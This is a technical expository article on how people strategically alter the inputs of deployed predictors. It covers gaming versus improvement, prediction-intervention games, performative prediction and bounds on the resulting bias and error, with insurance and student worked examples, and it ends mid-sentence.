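# How agents shift the average output of a deployed predictor, and what the shift costs in predictive error

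## What changes when people can respond to a predictor?

A predictor is a rule that uses measured facts about a person, firm or object to estimate something its user does not yet know, such as whether a borrower will repay a bank or whether an email is spam. People build predictors from past cases, assuming that new cases will resemble the old ones. That assumption becomes doubtful when the people a predictor affects can learn how it works, care about its output and control some of the facts that go into it, because they can change those facts after the predictor is deployed.

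*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that prices car policies by the estimated probability that the driver will file a claim. The estimate depends on the car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims in the insurer's records, but only the safety features affect claims. Colour may correlate with them only because, for example, reckless drivers prefer red. A driver can learn how each one affects her premium by requesting quotes on the insurer's website. Adding safety features lowers both the estimated and the true probability of a claim, but choosing a car of another colour lowers only the estimate, because it doesn't change how she drives.

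Picking the colour is gaming because it changes the prediction without changing the outcome. Adding safety features changes the prediction by changing the outcome, so it is improvement. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) bases the distinction on whether a feature is causal or only a proxy, since a person can change her true outcome only through a causal feature. Gaming need not be dishonest. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of parents who learn that the number of books at home predicts success at school and, without breaking any rule, buy books that nobody will open.

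### The prediction, the outcome and the error

A predictor takes in facts called covariates, written X, and estimates an outcome, written Y. For the insurer, Y is 1 if a driver files a claim and 0 if not. The leader, here the insurer, chooses and deploys the predictor and bears the consequences of its errors. The agent, which game theorists call the "follower", is the person, firm or population that responds to the predictor.

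Formally, a predictor is a function f that assigns a number f(x) to every combination x of covariate values. A natural choice is the conditional mean, f(x) = E[Y | X = x], which is the average outcome among cases with those values. If 15 of every 100 red cars lead to a claim, the conditional mean for red cars is 0.15. What makes this choice natural is the usual yardstick, the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of (Y − f(X))². For any f it splits into two parts:

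E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The variance term measures how much outcomes differ among cases with identical covariates, and no predictor that uses only those covariates can reduce it. The other term is the average squared gap between f and the conditional mean, so it is zero when f is the conditional mean. The average prediction, E[f(X)], is the mean of the predictor's outputs. For an insurer who charges in proportion to estimated risk, it determines premium revenue.

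When people respond to a predictor, its average prediction can fall and its error can rise even though the average outcome stays the same. Suppose that half of all cars are red and half grey, that 15% of the red ones and 5% of the grey ones lead to a claim, and that the insurer prices on colour alone. The average prediction is 10%, which matches the share of drivers who file a claim, and the MSE is 0.0875. Now every owner of a red car switches to a grey one. The average prediction drops to 5%, claims stay at 10%, and the MSE rises to 0.0925. The insurer's formula still predicts 5% for grey cars, but their conditional mean has risen to 10% because the reckless drivers now own grey cars too.

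Suppose instead that the claim rate is 15% for cars without a safety feature and 5% for cars with it, that the feature causes the whole difference, and that the insurer bases its prices on it. When every driver installs the feature, the average prediction again drops from 10% to 5%. This time claims also drop to 5%, and the MSE falls to 0.0475. The insurer therefore cannot tell from the average prediction alone whether the roads have become safer.

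### Causes, interventions and environments

To work out in general which changes carry over to the outcome, one needs a description of what causes what. A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, in which the variable is a function of its direct causes and of random noise. A graph with an arrow from every direct cause to its effect summarises the list. Kühne and colleagues use a small one, X₁ → Y → X₂, in which every variable is 0 or 1:

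- X₁ is 1 with probability e/10.
- Y is 1 with probability 3/4 if X₁ is 1, and with probability 1/4 if X₁ is 0.
- X₂ equals Y, except that with probability e/10 it takes the opposite value.

For example, X₁ could be whether a student took a course, Y whether she has mastered the material, and X₂ her result on a short, unreliable test. The number e is a parameter used below.

An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. It may fix a variable at a constant, as when a school makes the course compulsory, or change how a variable depends on its causes, as when the test questions leak. This assumes that the remaining equations still hold, an assumption Trygve Haavelmo discussed in econometrics in 1944 under the name of autonomy. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) rely on it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Kühne and colleagues rely on it too,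 but add the restriction that the agent can replace the equations of certain covariates but never the equation of Y. So a student who wants to change her mastery has to change something that causes it.

An environment is the joint distribution of covariates and outcome that a given set of equations produces. In the example, each value of e stands for one environment. Going from e = 1 to e = 8 replaces the equations for X₁ and X₂ but not the one for Y. Suppose the past data come from environments 1, 2 and 3. A classifier that predicts mastery for exactly those students who took the course is right 75% of the time in each. A classifier that uses the test result is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so it looks better on average on past data. In environment 8, where the test result is usually wrong, the test-based classifier is right 20% of the time, while the course-based classifier is still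 right 75% of the time.

The average prediction can still shift when a predictor is reliable in this way. The share of students with mastery rises from 30% in environment 1 to 65% in environment 8 because more students take the course. If the predictor is the conditional mean given X₁, its average rises by the same amount. Measuring such a shift requires a reference environment, usually the one in which nobody responds strategically.

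### One side commits and the other responds

The student example doesn't explain why environment 8 would ever occur. An agent may bring it about because he prefers it, given the predictor in use. Game theorists call this kind of interaction a Stackelberg game. One player commits to a choice, and the other sees it and then picks whatever suits him best. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes spam filtering this way. The email provider commits to a filter, and spammers write their messages with that filter in mind.

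The leader solves such a game backwards, by working out how the agent would respond to each possible predictor and then choosing the one with the lowest error after the response. The insurer with the red and grey cars might compare pricing on colour with a flat estimate of 10% for everybody. On past data, pricing on colour is slightly better, with an MSE of 0.0875 against 0.0900. If drivers can change colour freely, though, its MSE rises to 0.0925. The flat estimate gives nobody a reason to switch, so its MSE stays at 0.0900, and an insurer who anticipates the drivers' response chooses it.

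Much depends on whether the learner or the data generator moves first. Brückner and Scheffer point out that if the data generator had to move first, the learner would only need to fit a predictor to the altered data. A model in which both sides move at once fails when a spammer can test the filter before writing an email. They also warn against treating every agent as an enemy. A fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, and a learner that moves first and prepares for the greatest possible damage may give up accuracy unnecessarily.

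Most of the theory assumes that agents know the whole rule, but Podimata remarks that in practice they seldom do. Keeping the rule secret is still a poor defence. Hardt and colleagues argue that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often reconstruct it from its decisions. They add that the public may have good reason to want the classifier open, and that regulators sometimes require this.

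### Where the subject comes from

People worried that predictions could change what they predict long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, showed that a forecast can change the outcome and still be correct. Suppose a published forecast ŷ between 0 and 1 causes the outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at ŷ = 0 or above it at ŷ = 1, so if R is continuous, the two must be equal for some ŷ. A forecaster who publishes that value will be right. Economists took up the idea, but for decades statistics and machine learning continued to treat the source of the data as fixed, whatever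 predictor was deployed.

Work on strategic classification introduced agents who respond to a predictor into machine learning. Brückner and Scheffer had the predictor move first and the agent respond, and Hardt and colleagues built a theory of learning on that order of moves. In their game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a player called Contestant then changes his covariates at a cost. Jury's score is the share of cases in which the decision is correct for Contestant as he was before the change. Hardt and colleagues showed that, for some kinds of cost, a rule that scores close to the best possible can be found efficiently. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best score closely is computationally intractable. The model treats every change Contestant makes as gaming, because his correct classification is fixed before he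 moves.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out a broader framework that includes strategic classification as a special case. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, date the field of performative prediction to the appearance of that work in 2020. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of covariates and outcomes that results from deploying a predictor with parameters θ, and they judge the predictor by its expected loss under D(θ). In this framework, the outcome itself can respond to the prediction. For example, a bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. People can also change the outcome without meaning to manipulate the predictor. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention drivers who all follow a navigation system onto the fastest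 road and clog it. The framework does not specify what produces D(θ). The leader typically does not know this distribution, and much of the work concerns retraining on the data that each deployed predictor brings about.

Invariant causal prediction was developed for a different problem, finding causes in data. Peters and colleagues start from the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable interferes. Given data from several environments, such as experiments that disable different genes, they search for sets of covariates given which the distribution of Y does not vary. The set of direct causes should be among them. For a leader who faces an agent, the initial fact is as useful as the search, because a conditional mean based on the direct causes remains correct in environments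 that nobody has seen yet. But the environments in their paper come from experimenters or uncontrolled changes of circumstance, and no one selects them with a deployed predictor in mind.

In 2026 Kühne and colleagues combined these lines of work in what they called prediction-intervention games. The leader commits to a predictor first, as in strategic classification, and the error is measured on a distribution that depends on that predictor, as in performative prediction. A causal graph describes this dependence. The agent sees the predictor and picks an environment by intervening on the covariates it can change. The leader knows which covariates those are but may know little about what the agent wants. Because the leader has no responses to learn from before choosing a predictor, it cannot retrain and has to rely on the graph or on how the data varied across environments before deployment.

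## How is the game between leader and agent defined?

In a prediction-intervention game, the agent sees the leader's predictor f and picks an environment e from an available set 𝓔, and the leader then incurs the error of f in e. Specifying a game requires stating how the leader measures error, what the agent wants and which environments 𝓔 contains.

Kühne and colleagues write R_e(f) for the expected loss of f in environment e and V_e(f) for the agent's utility there. The loss can be the squared error or any other loss for which the mean of Y is the best single guess. The leader's problem is then

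minimise over f: sup { R_e(f) : e in 𝓔*(f) }

where 𝓔*(f) contains the agent's best responses to f, meaning the environments in 𝓔 that make V_e(f) as large as possible. If there is only one best response, the deployment error is simply R_e(f) in that environment. If there are several, the supremum (sup) selects the largest error among them or, when no largest one exists, the smallest number that none of them exceeds.

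The predictor affects both the error within an environment and the agent's choice of environment. In the terms of performative prediction, the agent's best response determines the distribution D(f) that follows deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues translate Stackelberg games in general into these terms in the same way.

In an example from Kühne and colleagues, the leader cannot rank two predictors without knowing the agent's objective. The agent chooses between two environments, e₀ and e₁, and Y has mean 0 and variance 1 in both. In e₀, X₁ = Y + ε₁ − 1 and X₂ = ε₂ − 1, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. In e₁, the agent has replaced X₁ with pure noise that also has mean 0 and variance 1. The first predictor is f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)/3. Its average prediction is 0 in e₀, where the two −1 terms cancel, and 1/3 in e₁. Its MSE is 2/3 in e₀ and 4/3 in e₁. An agent who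 wants a low average prediction therefore picks e₀, where f has the smaller error, while one who wants a high average picks e₁. The second predictor is 0 for everybody, which gives an MSE of 1 in both environments. This is worse than f if the agent wants low predictions and better if the agent wants high ones.

### What the agent wants

Drivers want a low estimate of their risk and loan applicants want a high estimate of their chance of repaying. If they care about nothing else, their utility is −E_e[f(X)] or E_e[f(X)]. Kühne and colleagues cover both cases, with or without a cost, in one formula:

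V_e(f) = E_e[α + β f(X) − c_e(X)]

The sign of β gives the direction in which the agent wants to move the average prediction, and its size determines how large a cost the agent will accept for a given shift. The cost c_e(X) can differ between environments and between people, but it cannot depend on f. The constant α does not affect the choice.

An adversarial agent instead wants the leader to be wrong, so V_e(f) = R_e(f), and the leader faces the largest error in 𝓔. This worst case also bounds the deployment error for every other agent, because their best responses are also in 𝓔. A leader who doesn't know what the agent wants can therefore prepare for the worst case, but risks being needlessly cautious, as Brückner and Scheffer warn. In the example with two environments, the worst-case error for f is 4/3, twice the error that an agent who wants low predictions would cause.

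### When several environments suit the agent equally well

Ties between environments are easy to produce. For example, suppose the insurer estimates a 10% chance of a claim for everybody, and a safety feature that half of all cars have lowers the claim rate from 15% to 5%. A driver who cares only about the premium gains nothing by adding or removing the feature, so all shares of equipped cars are equally good for her. But the insurer's MSE is 0.05 if every car has the feature, 0.09 if half do and 0.13 if none does, so the supremum over these tied environments is 0.13.

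*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), which is about electricity pricing, calls this treatment of ties pessimistic. An optimistic leader expects the agent to break ties in the leader's favour, which would make the insurer's error 0.05. Work on strategic classification usually settles ties by a fixed convention. Hardt and colleagues assume that an agent stays put when indifferent between moving and staying, which gives an error of 0.09 here. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023), agents who can move within a certain distance choose the closest of the equally good points. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) breaks ties by a fixed order of preference that the leader knows. These conventions don't always determine a single choice. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), for example, some candidates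 facing a linear rule and linear costs can reach acceptance through several changes of equal cost.

The supremum allows for indifferent drivers choosing whatever is worst for the insurer. They have no reason to do so, but an insurer who knows nothing about their habits can't rule it out, and therefore needs the supremum for a bound that holds however they break the tie.

The treatment of ties can determine whether a best predictor exists. The insurer who prices on colour faces claim rates of 15% for red cars and 5% for grey ones. Suppose it predicts 0.10 + δ for red and 0.10 − δ for grey, and repainting a car costs its owner as much as a rise of 0.04 in the estimate. As long as nobody repaints, the MSE is 0.0875 + (0.05 − δ)², so the insurer wants δ to be as close to 0.05 as possible. But owners of red cars repaint once 2δ, the resulting drop in their estimate, exceeds 0.04. At δ = 0.02 they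 are indifferent. If indifferent owners stay put, δ = 0.02 is the best choice, with an MSE of 0.0884. Under the supremum, the same choice is assigned an MSE of 0.0904, the value if they all repaint. The insurer then does better with δ just below 0.02 and keeps improving as δ approaches 0.02, so there is no best δ. In practice the difference is negligible, since the insurer can get as close to 0.0884 as it likes.

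### Which equations the agent can replace

To represent the agent's choice, Kühne and colleagues add a node E to the causal graph. Its arrows point to the covariates whose equations the agent can replace, and each value of E is one environment. Their main example has five covariates:

- X₂ affects X₁, Y and X₄.
- X₁ affects Y.
- Y affects X₃ and X₄.
- X₄ affects X₅.
- E affects X₁ and X₄.

For example, the variables could describe a student. Y is her mastery of a subject, X₁ her hours of study, X₂ her earlier schooling, X₃ her result on a supervised test, X₄ her homework mark and X₅ a prize for good homework. She can change her hours of study, and she can change her homework mark by copying.

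When the agent replaces the equation of a covariate X_j, the new equation may use the old inputs, fresh noise and any variable in a set A_j of permitted new inputs. In the example, A₁ is empty and A₄ contains X₁ and X₃. The student can therefore decide how much to copy after looking at her hours of study and her test result, even if homework marks didn't depend on either before. Each new input adds an arrow, so the graph after deployment can have more arrows than the graph for the training data.

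The extended graph must remain acyclic, so no path along the arrows may return to its starting point. Kühne and colleagues call this a timing condition. The student cannot base her copying on the prize, because the prize depends on the homework mark. She also cannot base her hours of study on her test result, her homework mark or the prize, because those all come later. If the graph had a cycle, the equations might have no solution or several, in which case choosing the equations would not determine a single distribution.

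No set A_j may contain Y, though mastery can still be an input to the new homework equation because it was an input to the old one. The agent can never replace the equation of the outcome Y, so no arrow leads from E to Y. Without this restriction, the leader could learn nothing certain about the future from past data. For example, an adversarial agent could replace the equation of Y with one that makes every prediction wrong.

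The restriction is an assumption about the world and can be false. It fails for a bank whose high interest rates cause defaults, because the prediction affects the outcome directly. It also fails if the agent can tamper with the record of the outcome, as when a student cheats on the exam that the leader uses to measure mastery.

### One agent for a whole population

In the game of Hardt and colleagues, Contestant is formally a single player who picks new covariates Δ(x) for every possible starting point x and whose payoff is an average over the population. This player can represent people who choose separately, such as drivers, because one person's change has no effect on another's payoff. The best rule for the population therefore assigns each person the y she would choose for herself, the one that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

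Kühne and colleagues extend the argument to people who don't know all the consequences of what they do. Let k(f, X, Y) be a person's payoff. She observes the values x_O of some variables that her own changes cannot affect. She then sets the covariates under her control to the values c that maximise

E_c[k(f, X, Y) | X_O = x_O]

which is her average payoff over everything still uncertain. The best c depends on what she observed, so her behaviour amounts to a rule g(x_O). If everybody follows this rule, the result is an environment in which g has replaced the old equations of those covariates. The average payoff in the population is the average of the expression above over all values of x_O. Since g makes the expression as large as possible for every x_O, and nobody's changes alter how common each x_O is, no other rule based on the same observations gives a higher average. One agent who chose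 for everybody would pick g as well, and the leader would face the same data.

Defining the environment takes more care when a person acts in stages. The student first chooses how many hours to study, then decides how much to copy after seeing her test result. Kühne and colleagues work backwards. They find the best amount of copying for each situation she might be in when the homework is due, then the best number of study hours given how she will copy later. This requires her to remember what she saw and did earlier. Her rules for studying and copying together again define one environment. When Kühne and colleagues replaced the population agent with individuals of this kind in their simulations, the results barely changed.

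The equivalence holds only if each person's payoff depends only on the predictor and on her own covariates and outcome. Applicants competing for 100 places violate this condition because one applicant's gain is another's loss, and an agent who cared about all of them would see no reason for them to use up resources competing. People must also be free to choose separately. If 𝓔 is a short list of complete environments, it may not include the one in which each person makes her best choice.

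### How far the agent may go

The intervention bound b limits how far the agent can move from the reference environment. 𝓔_b is the set of environments available at bound b. At b = 0 only the reference environment is available, and raising b adds environments without removing any. The quantity that b measures depends on the model.

In their simulations, Kühne and colleagues let the agent perturb X₁ and X₄ by adding a number between −b and b to each. The two numbers can differ, and both can vary from case to case. This cap limits only what the agent adds, so the covariates themselves can move further. In the linear version of the simulation, raising X₁ by b raises Y by b, which raises X₄ by 1.4b. If the agent also adds b to X₄, then X₄ rises by 2.4b in total, and X₅, which is 1.3 times X₄ plus noise, rises by 3.12b. How large a change the cap allows also depends on the units, since adding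 1 to a number of hours is a larger change than adding 1 to a number of minutes.

In the experiment on a physical device, the agent instead chooses among the nearest fraction b of 49 environments, ranked by distance from the reference environment. This gives it 5 environments at b = 0.1, 12 at 0.25 and 24 at 0.5. Equal steps in b are not equal steps in distance. Going from 5 to 12 environments raises the greatest available distance only from 0.48 to 0.52, while going from 12 to 24 raises it to 0.92. Three environments are tied at distance 0.48, and at b = 0.1 the third is unavailable only because of how the ranking breaks ties.

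Models of strategic classification usually limit each person's changes separately. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, a person with covariates x can move to any point within a distance r of x, and r can differ between people. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses a graph to specify which combinations of covariates a person can reach from her own. A graph can express limits that a distance cannot, such as that a tenant can become a homeowner but nobody can become younger.

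A cost can also act as a bound, as in work by Tom Yan, Shantanu Gupta and Zachary Lipton, mentioned by Kühne and colleagues, in which agents have a fixed budget for manipulation. When the agent instead subtracts the cost from its gain, the possible gain sets the limit. Hardt and colleagues label rejection −1 and acceptance 1, so acceptance is worth 2 and no agent will make a change that costs 2 or more to get it. For such a yes-or-no decision, the cost has the same effect as a rule that allows only changes costing less than 2. With a graded score the two differ, because an agent with a budget it cannot use elsewhere will spend it on a tiny gain, while an agent that subtracts the cost of each change from its gain will stop earlier.

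Finally, one can bound the distribution itself. In distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of statistics that prepares predictors for the worst of many possible distributions, the set is often a ball, meaning all distributions within a given distance of a reference distribution. Kühne and colleagues point out that such a ball generally differs from the set of distributions an agent can bring about. A ball around the insurer's past data contains distributions with the same cars and drivers but slightly more claims, which repainting cannot produce. It may also leave out the environment in which every red car has become grey, which is far from the past data but may be easy for the agent to bring about.

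Whatever its version, b describes the agent's freedom and is the same for every predictor that the leader considers. The predictor's manipulability is the largest mean-prediction shift that the agent can cause, plotted against b. For an agent who wants low predictions, the shift at b is

min over e in 𝓔_b of E_e[f(X)], minus E_ref[f(X)]

where E_ref is the average in the reference environment. For example, let b be the share of red cars whose owners can repaint them. If the insurer prices on colour, the shift is −5b percentage points. With a flat estimate it is zero for every b. The same contrast appears in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), where agents can move their covariates by a distance B and the classifier uses a weighted sum of them. The agents' best response is to move the full distance in the direction of the weights, which raises the sum by B times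 the length of the weight vector. Two classifiers with different weights therefore give agents different gains at the same B.

Because a larger b only adds environments, the exact curve can never turn back towards zero, though a measured curve can do so slightly. In the physical experiment, the agent estimates the averages from 500 observations per environment, and Kühne and colleagues measure the shift on 500 others. The agent tries to move the average prediction and faces no penalty for doing so. An adversarial agent may instead pick an environment with a large error and hardly any shift, which would make the predictor look less manipulable than it is.

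### Behaviour outside the game

In this game the agent knows the predictor and moves once. It can explore before it moves, as the agent in the physical experiment does when it samples each environment. But it cannot change a covariate, watch how the system reacts and then change the same covariate again, because that would create a cycle in the graph. Kühne and colleagues consider the single-move assumption realistic for people who alter an application before they submit it, and less so for people who adapt step by step. A spammer who sends test messages until one passes the filter adapts step by step. Giving each round its own copy of the covariates would avoid the cycle, but the leader would then have to know how the rounds depend on one another.

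Agents who act after seeing the outcome pose a further difficulty, because they can make a covariate depend on the outcome when it did not before. The sets A_j rule this out. They allow the student's copying to depend on her mastery, since homework marks already did, but they exclude a driver who has her car repainted because of an accident. Kühne and colleagues find the exclusion plausible when the outcome is hidden from the agent or occurs later. Where it fails, a set of covariates that the training graph marks as reliable may no longer have the same relation to the outcome after deployment.

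The game also fixes the order of moves. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* also covers agents who commit to a change before anyone chooses the classifier. It proves that, for a logistic regression model with a limit on distance, agents are never worse off when they go first. A large group that can organise itself might therefore prefer to move before the predictor, a case the prediction-intervention game doesn't cover.

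## How far can the agent move the average prediction, and what happens to the error?

The average prediction and the predictor's error both depend on the environment that the agent picks, and the prediction bias connects them. The bias in environment e is the average prediction minus the average outcome there:

B_e = E_e[f(X)] − E_e[Y]

The average prediction is therefore the average outcome plus the bias. Subtracting the same sum for the reference environment gives

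E_e[f(X)] − E_ref[f(X)] = (E_e[Y] − E_ref[Y]) + (B_e − B_ref)

The shift in the mean prediction equals the change in the average outcome plus the change in bias. This holds for every predictor and every pair of environments, regardless of the causal graph or the agent's goals.

The bias accounts for the whole fall of 5 percentage points in the average estimate when all owners of red cars switch to grey ones, while the outcome accounts for all of it when every driver installs the safety feature. If the average estimate falls from 10% to 5% and claims fall from 10% to 8%, the outcome accounts for 2 points and the bias for 3. The insurer can observe the shift as soon as it has sold its policies, but it has to wait for the claims before it can split the shift into these parts.

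If f is the conditional mean in the reference environment, B_ref is zero, because averaging E[Y | X] over all cases gives E[Y]. In other environments the bias can be large, unless the predictor is based on an invariant set of covariates, in which case the conditional mean given those covariates stays correct. Kühne and colleagues use the same averaging argument to show that the average prediction then equals the average outcome in every environment the agent can choose. The agent can therefore shift the average prediction only by shifting the average outcome by the same amount.

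### Why an unmatched shift causes error

The average square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Applied to the prediction error Y − f(X), whose mean is −B_e, this gives

E_e[(Y − f(X))²] = Var_e(Y − f(X)) + B_e²

A variance cannot be negative, so the MSE is at least B_e². If B_ref is zero, the MSE at deployment is at least the square of the difference between the shift in the average prediction and the shift in the average outcome. For example, if an agent lowers the average prediction by 0.6 and the average outcome falls by only 0.2, the MSE is at least (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

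This bound is weak when the outcome is hard to predict anyway. After the repainting, the insurer's squared bias is only 0.0025, while its MSE is 0.0925. A sharper bound uses the split of the MSE into the average variance of Y given X and the average squared gap between f(X) and the conditional mean. The average gap is B_e, and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so

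E_e[(Y − f(X))²] ≥ E_e[Var_e(Y | X)] + B_e²

In the repainting example, the two sides are equal, at 0.0900 + 0.0025. Repainting raises the variance term from 0.0875 to 0.0900 because colour no longer separates reckless drivers from careful ones once every car is grey. Half of the increase in MSE therefore comes from bias and half from lost information.

In this example, the MSE rises by only 6%, but premium revenue halves while claims stay the same. An insurer that looked only at the MSE could miss a loss that threatens its business.

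Bias raises the error above the lowest level achievable in the new environment, but not necessarily above its past level. Suppose the drivers who repaint their cars also fit equipment that the insurer ignores, and the overall claim rate falls to 2%. The insurer still predicts 5% for everybody, so its bias is 3 percentage points. Its MSE is 0.0205, far below the original 0.0875, because rare claims have little variance. Correctly predicting 2% for everybody would give an MSE of 0.0196.

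When the average outcome shifts by as much as the average prediction, the shift adds no squared bias, but it can still change the error through the variance term. The MSE falls when every driver installs the safety feature. When every driver removes it, the average prediction and the claim rate both rise to 15%, and the MSE rises to 0.1275 even though the insurer's estimates are still correct.

The link between bias and error holds for log loss as well as squared loss. Leaders often use log loss for yes-or-no outcomes. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. By Pinsker's inequality, a bias of B_e raises log loss by at least 2B_e² above the lowest achievable with the same covariates.

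### Error without a shift

The error can also rise while the average prediction stays the same. This happens if all the reckless drivers switch from red cars to grey ones and all the careful drivers switch from grey to red. Half of the cars are still red, so the average prediction is still 10%, which matches the unchanged claim rate. The insurer still predicts 15% for red cars, whose true rate is now 5%, and 5% for grey cars, whose true rate is now 15%. The overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average, but the squared gap is 0.01 for both colours, so the MSE rises from 0.0875 to 0.0975. This is higher than the MSE of 0.0925 when everybody chooses grey, which halves the average prediction.

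Drivers who want low premiums would not do this, because the careful ones would pay more. An adversarial agent might, and so might drivers whose taste in colour has changed. A leader who monitors only the average prediction will therefore catch some harmful responses and miss others.

### The largest shift for a linear predictor

The size of the shift depends on how the agent's changes spread through the other variables. Suppose every equation in the causal model is linear and the predictor is a weighted sum of covariates. The agent again adds an amount between −b and b, now written δ_j, to the equation of each covariate X_j it can manipulate.

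The total effect τ_j is the change in the prediction when the agent adds one unit to the equation of X_j and all other variables respond according to their own equations. It includes the weight that the predictor gives to X_j itself, as well as the weights of all covariates that X_j affects, directly or through Y. In a linear model these effects add up, so the mean-prediction shift is

Σ_j τ_j E[δ_j]

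Each average E[δ_j] lies between −b and b. To lower the average prediction as far as possible, the agent subtracts b wherever τ_j is positive and adds b wherever it is negative. The average prediction then falls by

b · Σ_j |τ_j|

The manipulability of a linear predictor is therefore linear in b, with a slope equal to the sum of the absolute total effects. An agent who wants the highest average reverses the sign of every change and raises the average by as much as an agent who wants the lowest average reduces it. Knowing more about each person doesn't help either agent, because the best change is the same for everyone.

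### A worked example

Kühne and colleagues give a linear model for the five-covariate graph in which the agent can change X₁ and X₄. With ε's for independent noise terms, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the equations are

- X₂ = ε₂
- X₁ = 1.1X₂ + 0.3ε₁ + δ₁
- Y = X₁ + 0.8X₂ + 0.4ε_Y
- X₃ = 1.2Y + 0.5ε₃
- X₄ = 1.4Y + 0.55X₂ + 0.2ε₄ + δ₄
- X₅ = 1.3X₄ + 0.2ε₅

The figures below are calculations from these equations, not results that Kühne and colleagues report. In the student example, Y is again mastery, X₁ study, X₂ earlier schooling, X₃ the test, X₄ homework and X₅ the prize. Suppose the school gives free tutoring to students with low estimated mastery. A student who wants a low estimate can study less, which makes δ₁ negative, or hand in deliberately bad homework, which makes δ₄ negative.

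In the reference environment both δ's are zero. The school compares three predictors, which are the conditional means of Y given X₁ and X₂, given X₁ to X₃, and given all five covariates. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and for normal variables the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up. X₁ and X₂ determine Y up to the noise 0.4ε_Y, which has variance 0.16 and precision 6.25. The test X₃ adds a precision of 1.2²/0.5² = 5.76, and the homework adds 1.4²/0.2² = 49. The prize adds nothing because it is only a noisier copy of the homework mark. The MSE is therefore 1/6.25 = 0.160 with X₁ and X₂, 1/12.01 = 0.083 with X₁ to X₃, and 1/61.01 = 0.016 with all covariates.

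The predictor that uses all covariates is

f(x) = 0.102x₁ − 0.234x₂ + 0.079x₃ + 0.574x₄

The predictor's weight on hours of study, X₁, is only 0.102, but one more unit of X₁ also raises Y by 1, X₃ by 1.2 and X₄ by 1.4. The prediction therefore rises by 0.102 + 1.2 × 0.079 + 1.4 × 0.574, which is 1. One more unit added to X₄ affects only X₄ and X₅, and X₅ has no weight, so the prediction rises by 0.574. The largest fall in the average prediction is 1.574b, compared with the 0.676b given by adding the weights on X₁ and X₄.

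For the two smaller predictors, the total effect of X₁ is also 1, and the total effect of X₄ is 0 because neither predictor uses anything that X₄ affects. In all three cases the agent does best by subtracting b from X₁, so the students' mastery falls by b. With the predictor that uses all covariates, the agent also subtracts b from X₄, which lowers the prediction by a further 0.574b without changing mastery.

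| Covariates used | MSE without response | Mean-prediction shift | Change in average outcome | Change in bias | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ to X₅ | 0.016 | −1.574b | −b | −0.574b | 0.016 + 0.329b² |
| X₁ to X₃ | 0.083 | −b | −b | 0 | 0.083 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.160 | −b | −b | 0 | 0.160 |

Subtracting a constant from X₄ doesn't change the variance of the prediction error, so the deployment error rises by exactly the squared bias, (0.574b)² = 0.329b². For small b, the predictor that uses every feature is still the most accurate. At b = 0.25 its MSE is 0.037, less than half that of the next-best predictor, although the agent can move its average prediction further. Its error exceeds that of the predictor with X₁ to X₃ once b passes about 0.45, and that of the predictor with X₁ and X₂ once b passes about 0.66. At b = 1 its error is 0.345, more than twenty times its value without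 a response. A school that knew the students' exact response could correct each prediction for it, but the table assumes that the school deploys the predictors unchanged.

The crossing is at 0.45 because the standard deviation of u is 0.451, where u is the difference between a student's homework mark and the mark expected from X₁, X₂ and X₃. Including homework adds 0.574u to the prediction, which lowers the MSE in the reference environment by 0.574² times the variance of u. When the agent subtracts b from every mark, the MSE rises by 0.574² times b². The factor 0.574² cancels, so including homework stops reducing the MSE once b exceeds the standard deviation of u. The same reasoning applies whenever a leader considers adding one covariate to a linear predictor with normal variables and the agent can shift that covariate by a constant. Including the covariate lowers the MSE only if the shift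 is smaller than the covariate's standard deviation around the value expected from the other covariates.

This scatter can be much smaller than the covariate's overall spread. Homework marks have a standard deviation of 3.29, and a change of about a seventh of that cancels the benefit of including them. The weight on X₄ is large because homework marks track mastery closely, which is also why a small distortion in them adds substantial error.

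In this model, error can also rise without a shift in the average prediction. Suppose the agent leaves X₁ alone and tosses a coin for each student to decide whether to add b to X₄ or subtract it. The average prediction doesn't move, but the MSE is again 0.016 + 0.329b². An adversarial agent can do more damage because the model allows δ₄ to depend on Y, X₂ and ε₄, which the agent can use to predict part of the predictor's error. If the agent adds b whenever it expects the prediction to be too high and subtracts b whenever it expects it to be too low, the MSE becomes 0.016 + 0.109b + 0.329b². The upward and downward changes are equally common, so the average still doesn't move. The MSE now reaches 0.083 at b of about 0.31, compared with 0.45 under the coin toss.

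### When a limit applies to several changes together

A cap of b on each covariate lets the student cut her study by b and spoil her homework by b as well. If both changes draw on the same limited time or willingness to take risks, a limit on their combined size is more realistic. A norm, written ‖δ‖, measures this combined size. If the agent must keep ‖δ‖ at or below b for each person, it can lower the average prediction of a linear predictor by at most b times the dual norm of the total effects:

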